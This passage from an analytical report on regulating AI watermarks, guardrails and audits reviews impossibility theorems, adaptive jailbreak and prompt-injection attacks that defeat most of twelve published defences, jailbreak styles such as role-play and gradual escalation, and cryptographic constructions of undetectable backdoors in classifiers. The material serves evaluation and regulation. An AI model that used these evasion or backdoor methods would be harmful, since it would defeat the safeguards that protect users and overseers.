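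The proof does not rule out weaker robustness, because it requires an attacker who can move far from the original text through many small changes. If the definition covers only texts that differ from the original by up to a stated amount, the attacker cannot move that far, and a scheme may be able to resist every permitted change. Robustness certificates for images are limited in the same way.

The attacker in the theorem also doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the text. That doesn't matter to a student who would accept a different essay that gets the same grade. Someone who needs the exact wording of a text, such as a fake press release that newspapers are already quoting, has far less freedom to change it. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks are useful for tracing exact copies, keeping AI-generated text out of training data and making misuse harder, though they won't stop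 a determined attacker.

The theorem helps to interpret "as far as this is technically feasible". Where its assumptions hold, no provider can comply with a rule that marks must survive every attempt to remove them, a problem that some rules on guardrails share. But a provider can't use the theorem to excuse a mark that disappears after a spelling correction. The code doesn't distinguish between these cases. Its list of "typical processing operations" that marks should survive includes changing the file format and paraphrasing but sets no limit for either, so paraphrasing covers both correcting a few phrases and rewriting every sentence.

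Open-weight models raise a separate problem because people who download a model choose the software that runs it, so they can leave out a watermark like Kirchenbauer's, which is part of that software. The code encourages developers to build watermarks into the model instead. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) claim a provable guarantee for such watermarks in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*. A standard that relied on their proof would have to include the proof's assumptions about the attacker.

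### The numbers in a testable clause

With the statistical test, a committee could write a clause of this kind:

*For English prose of at least 400 tokens, the detector shall flag no more than 1 in 90,000 texts written without the system, at least 95% of the system's unedited texts, and at least 70% of its texts after the edits in the published test set.*

The figures are illustrative but realistic. A model that chooses marked tokens 65% of the time would meet the first two limits at 400 tokens. If editing reduced the rate of marked tokens to chance for 80 of those 400, the average number of marked tokens would fall from 260 to 248, and the detector would still flag about 72% of the texts.

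| Number to fix | What the code provides | Who could choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest text | 200 tokens, with "at least a basic level of reliability" | A standards committee, with regular updates |
| False-positive rate | "Low error rates" | The Commission or the legislature |
| Share of AI texts missed | "Low error rates" | A standards committee |
| Permitted editing | A list of operations without amounts | A standards committee, with the AI Office |

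Engineers can determine the shortest text that a watermark can reliably mark, and under the code, the limit of 200 tokens is expected to fall as methods improve. Choosing a false-positive rate is a different kind of decision because it determines how many people will be falsely accused. A newspaper that checks a suspicious article before calling the author can tolerate more errors than a university that expels students. The rule should therefore set either one strict limit on the false-positive rate for all uses or different limits for different uses.

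An assessor couldn't easily confirm such a low rate by experiment. To be 95% confident that it is no higher than 1 in 90,000, she would need about 270,000 human texts with no false alarms. She could instead use test vectors to check that the detector builds its lists correctly from the key, and then calculate the rate. A few thousand outputs are enough to measure the share of missed texts, but she has to choose the prompts herself, because a provider could test only on stories and essays, where the model has many words to choose from.

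At present, the providers choose these numbers. The European Commission's code lets them use internal benchmarks and industry practice until recognised test methods exist, particularly ones endorsed by the Commission's AI Office. The authorities can review the results but have no common limit to compare them with. According to HSF Kramer's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (2026), an earlier draft would have required providers using alternatives to the code's own techniques to prove equal performance with independently verified benchmarks. Under the final version, documented internal tests are enough for now, so one provider could report a false-positive rate of 5% as "low" and another could report 1 in 90,000 as "low".

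## What impossibility proofs imply for AI security rules

A rule that watermarks must survive every attempt to remove them can be impossible to meet. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, claims to have proved that, similarly, no set of guardrails can stop every jailbreak. His paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), extends a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to AI and was published in IEEE Security & Privacy in May. On 9 June NIST announced that the proof supports moving from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updating. If that is right, a regulator could cite the proof as the reason for requiring regular updates.

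### The theorem and its proof

In 1931 Gödel showed that any consistent, finite set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs. A short program can print a million zeros, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record. Chaitin showed that every proof system has a limit on the program lengths it can reason about in this way. Nearly all long strings need a program longer than the limit, but the system can't prove this for any particular string.

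Vassilev (2025), the preprint of the same paper, applies this to prompts. Γ (gamma) is the set of prompts that a policy blocks. A checker, C, receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. The argument has six steps:

1. Γ is infinite, because an attacker can lengthen any forbidden prompt by adding a harmless sentence in front of it.
2. Choose a large number n. For a prompt x in Γ, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
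3. Only a finite number of programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. T is therefore true for infinitely many prompts in Γ.
4. Write a program that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, with a steadily rising limit on their length. It outputs the first prompt for which C accepts a proof of T.
5. This program is short, because n appears in it only once and takes up about log₂ n bits. If n is a million and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is about 10,020 bits.
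6. If the program ever output a prompt, C would have accepted a proof that no program of a million bits or fewer can output it, yet a program of 10,020 bits just did. C accepts only true statements, so the program never finds a proof.

For every checker, some true statement has no proof that the checker accepts. Vassilev concludes that, for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

### The gap between the proof and jailbreaks

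The conclusion doesn't follow, because T is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a guardrail doesn't need that length. To block a request for bomb instructions, a filter only has to detect that the policy forbids it. Vassilev gives "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable" (Π is the policy) as an example of a statement to check, but his proof uses a different statement. The prompts in the proof also all come from Γ, which he defines as the prompts that the policy blocks.

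A simple policy shows the gap. Suppose a company forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". A one-line program can enforce this without error. Yet Γ is infinite and all six steps apply, so for some prompts containing "bomb", T is true but C can't prove it, even though the filter blocks them.

Step 4 has another problem. As written, the program goes through every prompt in Γ up to a given length, so it needs a procedure for determining which prompts the policy forbids, and that procedure would already be a perfect filter.

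In NIST's announcement, Vassilev also says that some prompt can always potentially "evade and defeat any defensive infrastructure". A guardrail that refuses every prompt is a counterexample, since it lets no attack through. Vassilev could reasonably exclude this guardrail as useless, since he defines an aligned system as one that also processes acceptable prompts, but the proof never uses that condition.

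Vassilev offers a second theorem for real systems, which accept only prompts of limited length. Here short programs may be able to output every forbidden prompt, in which case T is false for all those prompts. He counts this as satisfying the theorem because C accepts no proof of T, although the theorem requires a true statement. Limiting the length also makes the number of prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. Vassilev is right that nobody could test them all, because one prompt can now be as long as a shelf of books, but this practical limit doesn't depend on Gödel's results.

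Nobody appears to have published a detailed criticism of Vassilev's proof as of November 2026. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) discusses more than a dozen related results, but not his. The trade press repeated his claim without examining the proof. For example, Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) says the proof demonstrates the claim in its title.

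### The case for continuous monitoring without the theorem

The approach NIST presents has three elements. Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, constantly look for new jailbreaks. Developers update the guardrails against each jailbreak the red teams find. Operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

Even a valid proof that every guardrail has a hole would give no reason to expect that updating guardrails helps, because it would apply equally to a guardrail updated yesterday. It also wouldn't show how hard the holes are to find, and a hole that would take attackers a thousand years to find poses little risk.

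Experience with attacks provides better support. Vassilev describes several attacks that have worked, such as wrapping a request in a role-play, escalating gradually over a long conversation, or drawing a forbidden word with keyboard characters. He also says that prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time in a large public competition in 2025. These results are good reasons to keep looking for weaknesses and to plan for failure. They are weaker evidence for updating, because a steady supply of new attacks could also mean that updates achieve little.

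Help Net Security also reports that a Stanford laboratory bypassed the guardrails of two older models, Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and GPT-4o in 57%. But the laboratory used fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. A theorem about prompts doesn't explain this result, and blocking newly discovered prompts wouldn't prevent it.

Vassilev argues for updates as a way to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. Companies patch ordinary software for the same reason. To decide whether this works for AI, a regulator would need to know how much each update raises the cost of the next successful attack.

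### A limit on guardrails that rewrite prompts

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, include usefulness in their theorem. They prove that no program that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it can meet three conditions at once: similar prompts get similar rewrites, safe prompts stay unchanged, and every resulting output is safe. The theorem assumes that prompts form a continuous space without gaps.

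Suppose a program rewrites prompts to make them safe, but leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. Suppose also that all prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1 according to their danger score, and that scores below 0.5 count as safe. The program must leave the prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt isn't safe. Replacing every prompt with the same harmless question would make all outputs safe, but nobody would use the product.

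Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified the mathematics, but it can't verify that the three conditions describe real guardrails, and often they don't. Bhatt and colleagues exclude filters that simply block a prompt, output filters, refusal training, and human review. The basic theorem also guarantees only a failure exactly at the threshold. Proving that clearly unsafe prompts get through requires a further assumption about how steeply the danger rises.

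Text is also discrete, with nothing halfway between two neighbouring prompts. Bhatt and colleagues deal with this by fitting continuous functions to data from separate prompts, so the point where the defence fails may not correspond to any prompt a person could type.

### Rice's theorem and programs written by AI

Three papers from November 2026 start from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code, then stops if the answer is "runs forever" and runs forever if the answer is "stops", making the answer wrong.

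Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is that no such number exists, so the program is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true. A gatekeeper who could classify every program correctly could therefore settle the conjecture and every other open question that can be put in this form.

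In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved a general theorem about properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property.

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to agents that write and run code. For any program that people agree is dangerous, other programs can do exactly the same thing with completely different code. A guardrail that blocked all of these programs and no others would have to determine whether any given program behaves this way, which Rice's theorem rules out.

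Amer and colleagues extend the result to outputs in general. They call a guardrail sound if it blocks every forbidden output and permissive if it passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any string of text, a guardrail can be both if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks it. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would delete files when run is not. Every guardrail for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes, because if it made only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would produce an algorithm that decides the policy.

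This argument avoids the faults in Vassilev's because it concerns whether an output is forbidden and counts wrongly blocked outputs as mistakes. But Amer and colleagues point out that their results set no minimum for the average error rate, so a guardrail that makes infinitely many mistakes may still be accurate in ordinary use.

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million small random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but a test of 128 steps missed none. He then wrote programs to fool particular checkers. Every checker that did less work than running the program for the full time allowed misjudged the program written to fool it. An attacker who knows the guardrail can do the same, so a good record on ordinary programs is weak evidence of security.

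A rule-maker can make any policy decidable by redefining its terms. If "harmful" means "flagged by this classifier", a guardrail that runs the classifier enforces the policy perfectly. A proof of this would be valid but, as with McLean's System Z, would not show that the guardrail prevents harm in the everyday sense.

### Restricted languages, conservative refusal and monitors

A developer can avoid the limit by restricting what the agent may write. For example, if a plan may contain at most twenty calls to approved tools and no loops, every plan has a known end, and a program can check each call against the policy. This also supports the proposal to write CaMeL's plans in a simpler language. The restriction fails if an approved tool can run arbitrary code. Franco and Gershenson show that an agent can then pass the dangerous program to that tool as data while calling only approved tools.

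Another way is to refuse whatever the guardrail can't prove safe. The Linux operating system does this with eBPF programs, which are small programs that run in its core. Its verifier rejects some safe programs along with the dangerous ones. FIDES also rejects safe input when it refuses to use a genuine address from an email.

A gatekeeper that never certifies an unsafe program must also refuse to certify some safe ones. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that looks for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. Certifying this program would cause it to open the safe, so the gatekeeper can't certify it. Without a certificate, the program never opens the safe, so the gatekeeper has refused a safe program. Blocking more outputs can also do harm. Amer and colleagues warn that the blocked outputs may include warnings and remedies, as when a filter on poisons blocks advice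 on treating a poisoned child.

The third option is to check actions while the program runs. A monitor can wait for the command to open the safe and block it, without having to settle Goldbach's conjecture. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can stop every forbidden sequence of actions without stopping any permitted one if and only if an algorithm can recognise the forbidden sequences. This condition is much easier to meet, since a policy can list the forbidden actions. The result supports the design of the policy engines in FIDES and CaMeL.

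### Finite computers and weak filters

Real computers have limited time and memory, which makes these questions decidable in principle. If a rule covers only what a program does in its first hour, the gatekeeper can run it in isolation for an hour and watch. But Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can be much faster than this in the worst case, because a program could run such a checker on itself and use the remaining time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

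Franco and Gershenson give a similar limit for testing agents. An agent that remembers only ten numbers between 0 and 99 can have 100^10, or 10^20, different memories. A tester who can run the agent but not read its code may need to see how it responds with each one. At a billion per second, that would take about 3,000 years. They also show that reading the code doesn't make the problem easy in general.

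In 2025 Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved a limit on filters that are weaker than the model they guard. Amer and colleagues summarise the result as showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, an efficient filter may not exist even where a slower program could enforce the policy exactly. This matters because developers usually want a filter that needs much less computation than the model. Villa and colleagues likewise expect a model that only checks answers to be about as complex as the one that writes them. But the 2025 proof doesn't give an error rate for any actual filter, so a regulator can't use it to reject a product.

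### What a rule can require

These theorems are a good reason not to require a guardrail to block every harmful output and no harmless one, at least where "harmful" depends on what the output does. No provider could comply with such a clause. If the clause required only that harmful outputs be blocked, a provider could comply by refusing everything. The rule should therefore limit both the harmful outputs that get through and the harmless ones that are blocked.

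The table shows the trade-off with invented figures for a chatbot that receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Setting of the filter | Harmful prompts let through | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50 | 999 |
| Medium | 10 | 9,990 |
| Strict | 1 | 99,900 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 999,000 |

No theorem determines which row is best, because that depends on how much damage a harmful answer does and how much people lose when the chatbot refuses to help. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy state which kinds of error are acceptable and at what rates, describe the expected use and the attacker, and make someone responsible for reviewing mistakes.

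A security rule has to specify the adversary because average error rates assume ordinary users. In the medium setting, the filter stops 99% of harmful prompts. If an attacker tries 100 different prompts and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. Franco and Gershenson accordingly offer separate definitions of approximate safety, one based on the probability of danger in normal use and another on how hard it is to construct a dangerous input. The work needed to check the second definition exactly grows exponentially with the required difficulty. In practice, a standard would have to specify a team of attackers, their access and their time, and then limit how often they may succeed.

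Pérez-Acle also suggests choosing requirements that an assessor can confirm from a finite record. For example, an assessor can confirm from such a record that a program published a signed attestation before it acted, but not that an arbitrary program will never leak a secret. This makes rules easier to check but favours process over outcome, because a program can publish its attestation and then do something harmful.

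None of the theorems supports a particular monitoring schedule. Whether a provider should test its guardrails every week or only after each change to the model depends on how fast new jailbreaks appear, how long a repair takes and how serious the consequences are. A regulator has to get this information from incident reports and tests.

Deadlines for fixing jailbreaks could depend on their severity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft rating system for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each jailbreak gets four scores from 0 to 3, for how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. These scores determine an overall rating from low to critical. A rule could require a provider to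 fix a critical jailbreak within days and allow longer for a minor one. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

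## What tests can show about a proved or claimed property

A rule that sets deadlines for fixing jailbreaks depends on tests to find them. If a maker claims that its filter blocks every request for bomb instructions, one request that gets through refutes the claim, and anyone can confirm the failure by sending that request again. Tests can't prove the claim, however many requests the filter blocks, because the claim also covers requests nobody has tried. If the maker claims only that the filter blocks 99% of requests, one failure doesn't refute the claim, and the assessor has to use statistics to estimate the block rate.

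### Random trials

Suppose an assessor picks 3,000 questions at random from a chatbot's ordinary use and finds no harmful answer. If the chatbot fails on a share p of such questions, the chance of seeing no failure is:

(1 − p)^3000

If a system's failure rate is 0.1%, the chance that it gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure is about 5%. An assessor who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. For other numbers of trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

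If an assessor tests a chatbot on 3,000 randomly sampled prompts and finds no harmful answers, she can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. If she finds one harmful answer, that limit rises to about 0.16%. A chatbot that fails 0.1% of the time would give about 10,000 harmful answers in ten million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, she would need about three million trials without a failure.

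The calculation assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as the assessor, but an attacker chooses prompts deliberately. Suppose one prompt in a trillion switches off the filter. The chance that 3,000 random prompts include one is about 3 in a billion, but an attacker who knows such a prompt succeeds every time.

Random trials can support a claim about every attack only if a proof connects the trials to that claim. Randomised smoothing has such a proof for small changes to an image, but no similar theorem exists for a chatbot's refusals.

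### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Without a proof, the assessor has to imitate the attacker. Researchers often do this with a fixed list of prompts that worked against earlier models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. The original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

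Most of these attacks were automated. A program proposes prompts, scores how close each one came to succeeding, and uses the best to propose better ones. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
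| RPO | Adds optimised instructions to the prompt | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter prompts or outputs | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters prompts or outputs | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden test task | Every case tested |
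| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Fixed lists of attacks had given very different results. The standard attacks in AgentDojo had a success rate as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2% against their defense.

Even the automated attacks missed some weaknesses. In a selection of cases that both people and a search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while the people together succeeded in all. A laboratory that runs only automated attacks and finds nothing therefore has weak evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust, and can at most show that determined attempts to break it failed.

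These success rates don't show which defence is best, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test set-up and used different attacks. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether an attack was possible, not how much computing power it needed. A regulator may care how difficult an attack is, because a filter that stops only casual attackers still prevents some harm. The 12 defences don't include systems such as FIDES and CaMeL, which enforce a policy with ordinary software.

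The results are a strong argument against printing a list of test prompts in a standard, since makers could train their models to refuse those prompts. The standard could instead set the number of queries, the computing power and the hours of expert time that testers get, and let them study the defence before they attack. Results would then be harder to reproduce, because a more skilled team will find more weaknesses. Using two independent teams would reduce this problem but raise the cost.

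Evaluators also have to decide which attacks succeeded. They often leave this to another AI model, but Nasr and colleagues found that such models can be fooled too, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

### How a privacy audit refutes a claimed epsilon

A claim of differential privacy is easier to test because it includes a number that an experiment can show to be wrong. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect a procedure's outputs, and a privacy audit tries to detect that effect.

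Suppose an auditor trains many models with Alice's record and many without it. She then runs an attack that examines each model and answers "yes" if it seems to have learned from the record. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the record that get a "yes". The false positive rate (FPR) is the same share for models trained without it. If S is the set of models for which the attack answers "yes", the definition of differential privacy requires:

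TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Solving for ε gives:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If the attack outputs "yes" for 30% of the models trained with the record and 1% of those trained without it, and δ is negligible, then ε is at least ln(30), or about 3.4. A company that claimed an ε of 2 would be wrong, because an ε of 2 limits the ratio of the two rates to about 7.4.

This attack misses Alice's record in 70% of the models trained with it. If half the models were trained with the record and half without, the attack is right 64.5% of the time. An auditor who knew only this accuracy could conclude no more than that ε is at least 0.6. Auditors therefore look for attacks that rarely give a false "yes", even if they miss most of the models trained with the record.

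The auditor also has to allow for chance. If an attack returns "yes" for one model trained with the record and for none trained without it, the formula gives an infinite ε, but testing a few more models could change the result completely. To get a reliable bound, she uses the lowest plausible true positive rate and the highest plausible false positive rate. The table shows the effect for the same observed rates of 30% and 1%.

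| Models trained with the record | Models trained without it | Lower bound on ε, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.2 |

### The audit of Backpropagation Clipping

An audit can reveal errors in software even when the mathematics behind it is correct. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested a training method called Backpropagation Clipping. Its developers had published a program that recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy, and they claimed an ε of 0.21 with a δ of 10^-5.

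The auditors proceeded as follows:

1. They took an image from outside the training data, gave it a wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in one corner to make it stand out. They chose it by trying 25 images and keeping the one that gave the highest bound on ε.
2. They used further trial models to set a threshold for the model's error on this image. An error below the threshold would count as a "yes".
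3. They threw away all these trial models, because testing an attack on the data used to design it exaggerates its success.
4. They trained 100,000 new models on the 60,000 ordinary images and another 100,000 with the extra image added.

The attack answered "yes" for 4,922 of the models trained with the extra image and 174 of the others, a ratio of about 28. An ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of only about 1.2. After accounting for chance, the auditors concluded that ε was above 2.79, with a probability of error below one in ten billion. They needed so many models only to reach this level of certainty. They estimated that 1,000 models and about eight hours on one graphics processor would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

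The cause was a mistake in calculating the noise. The program averaged over batches of 4,096 images, so it had already divided each image's contribution by 4,096 before limiting its size. It divided by 4,096 again when calculating how much noise to add, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began fixing the program, although the correct amount of noise makes the model considerably less accurate.

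Two of the method's six developers, Joseph Near and David Darais, later helped write NIST's guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, so even experts can make such mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar errors in other programs, and they recommend auditing even methods with a correct proof. They also point out that a failed attack on this image would not have confirmed the program's privacy, because the guarantee covers every possible image.

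Auditors can also test the parts of a program separately. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes a method that runs each component that adds noise many times on fixed inputs, estimates that component's privacy loss, and combines the estimates into one for the whole program. This avoids repeating the slow parts and doesn't rely on the program's own privacy accounting. But auditors need access to the program's internal steps, and the result covers only the inputs and code path they tested.

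### Auditing with one training run

Training hundreds of models is feasible for handwritten digits but not for a large language model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to audit a single run by testing many records at once:

1. The auditor prepares a set of test records, called canaries, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
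2. The developer trains the model once.
3. The auditor scores each canary by how strongly the model seems to have learned it.
4. She guesses that the canaries with the highest scores were in the data and those with the lowest were not. She makes no guess about the rest.

If δ is 0, differential privacy limits the chance that each guess is right to:

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

If ε is 1, an auditor can expect at most about 73% of her guesses to be right. For 1,000 guesses, that is about 731, and luck rarely adds more than about 30. If 800 are right, she can therefore reject the claim that ε is 1 and conclude with 95% confidence that it is at least about 1.25.

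Steinke and colleagues used 5,000 canaries to test this on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photos. They gave the auditor the strongest access, so she could see the weights after every training step and choose how each canary would affect them.

| ε from the proof | Lower bound from the audit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

An audit like this would catch a company that claimed an ε of 1 when the proof supported only 8, but not a company that claimed 4. The bounds were weaker when the auditor could add only ordinary images and see only the final model, and additional training data weakened them further.

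Part of the gap comes from the method itself. In the rare failures that δ allows, a procedure could reveal many records at once. An auditor with only one run can't rule out that her good guesses came from such a failure, so she must report a lower ε. Steinke and colleagues illustrate this with a procedure that adds bell-curve noise to each person's yes-or-no answer. Its true ε is 4.38 at a δ of 10^-5, but their method gives a lower bound of about 2.7 at best. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) also notes that even careful tuning doesn't close this gap.

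Some methods give better bounds with more computing. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports tight estimates on standard benchmarks with about twice the usual amount.

The auditor should also fix the number of guesses before seeing the results. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers and reported the best bound, which they acknowledge reduces the stated confidence. That may be acceptable in research, but a maker whose product fails an official audit could reasonably object.

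### Audits of language models in 2026

Current audits can easily detect whether a developer used differential privacy to fine-tune a language model, but they reveal little about the value of ε. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested two models with about a billion parameters each. The scores below show how often the attack ranks a text from the training data above one from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

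| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Without differential privacy | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| ε = 8 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ε = 5 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| ε = 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

With a negligible δ, an attacker who starts from even odds could reach 95% certainty at an ε of 3 and near certainty at an ε of 8. Yet the attack did no better than chance in either case. Realistic texts may leak much less than the definition allows, since it covers even the most revealing text possible. The attack may also be too weak. An audit that finds nothing can't distinguish between these explanations, so a regulator couldn't use this audit to check whether a company that claims an ε of 3 really used 8.

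The choice of canaries makes a large difference. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on emails from the energy company Enron. They made canaries by having a language model write emails at a high "temperature", a setting that makes it choose less likely words more often. These emails were odd enough to stand out but similar enough to real ones for Gemma to learn them. They were easier to detect than canaries made from random tokens, real emails or invented personal details.

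In tests with differential privacy on a smaller Gemma model, the new canaries revealed leaks in some cases where no other kind gave a significant result. A maker could therefore pass an audit by choosing weak canaries. A standard should let the assessor choose them, which means involving her before training begins.

Some companies hope to avoid the problem by keeping the fine-tuned model private and publishing only text it has written. Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 emails with their fine-tuned model and trained another model on them. From this second model, they could often tell which canaries had been in the original data, and they could reconstruct parts of some. The emails still revealed much less than the fine-tuned model did. Most of these experiments didn't use differential privacy, so they don't show that private training fails. Mitchell and colleagues call low leakage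 in an audit a "necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private, and they recommend combining audits with methods such as DP-SGD.

### Backdoors that tests can't find

Audits and jailbreak tests look mainly for accidental weaknesses, but a dishonest supplier can also build one in deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model and keeps a secret key. The key lets it tell any customer how to change a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds nothing wrong, because ordinary applications almost never contain such a change.

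"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a supplier can hide a backdoor in any classifier from testers who can only send it inputs. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which is also the assumption behind undetectable watermarks. Without the supplier's secret key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models give different answers.

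The proof uses digital signatures. The backdoor opens only if part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and only the holder of the key can produce one. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that opens it. Seeing other people's successful inputs doesn't help her, since secure signatures are hard to forge even for someone who has seen valid ones.

An assessor with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, since this construction doesn't hide it. For certain simple networks, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which the backdoor stays hidden even from an assessor who has all the weights and training data. One version relies on certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) being hard to solve, as does the security of ML-KEM. The supplier runs the agreed training method on the agreed data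 and tampers only with the random numbers, much as somebody could have tampered with the points in Dual_EC_DRBG.

This stronger theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer of random features, whereas developers usually train all of a network's layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. It doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor from an assessor who has the weights of a current language model.

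The theorem shows that a backdoored classifier will pass any efficient test based on queries alone practically as often as the version without the backdoor. A laboratory using such tests can still measure the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the backdoor hardly ever affects them, but it can't certify that the classifier has no backdoor. This is a stronger limit than the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where better attackers found what earlier tests had missed.

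Goldwasser and colleagues also call their result a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. Even if an ideal training method produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool, a supplier could produce one that looks identical but can be fooled by a small change to any input. The result doesn't invalidate existing robustness certificates, because a reliable verification tool would not certify a backdoored model at a radius that includes the harmful change. But if the tool were fast and often certified honest models at that radius, it would reveal which models had backdoors, contradicting the theorem. For the simple networks in the stronger theorem, a fast and reliable tool must therefore fail to certify nearly all honest models too, at least at radii large enough to include the backdoor's changes.

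### Removing backdoors without finding them

A customer may be able to disable a backdoor that she can't detect, but training the model a little more won't always work. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a supplier can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

Smoothing the model with random noise, as is done for robustness certificates, works better. If the noise is much larger than the input changes that trigger the backdoor, the backdoor stops working, whatever the supplier did to the model. But a supplier who knows how much noise the customer will add can design a backdoor that needs larger changes. Adding more noise would block that backdoor too, but would make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

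In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan developed methods that use mathematical structure in the correct answers. In the simplest case, the correct answer f is a weighted sum of the input's numbers. For any list of numbers r:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The customer can get the answer for x without the model's weights by picking a large random r, querying the model on x + r and on r, and subtracting the second answer from the first. Both inputs look random, so altering x to open the backdoor no longer has any effect. The customer repeats this with different values of r in case the model makes an occasional mistake.

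The method depends on knowing that the correct answers have such a structure. Some scientific measurements may have one, but nobody knows a similar formula for whether a loan is sound or an essay is harmful. For most AI products, an assessor who wants to rule out backdoors therefore needs evidence about the training, including the source of the random numbers used in it.

### Evidence and access for each property

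The table assumes that the standard has already set the threat model and any numerical limits.

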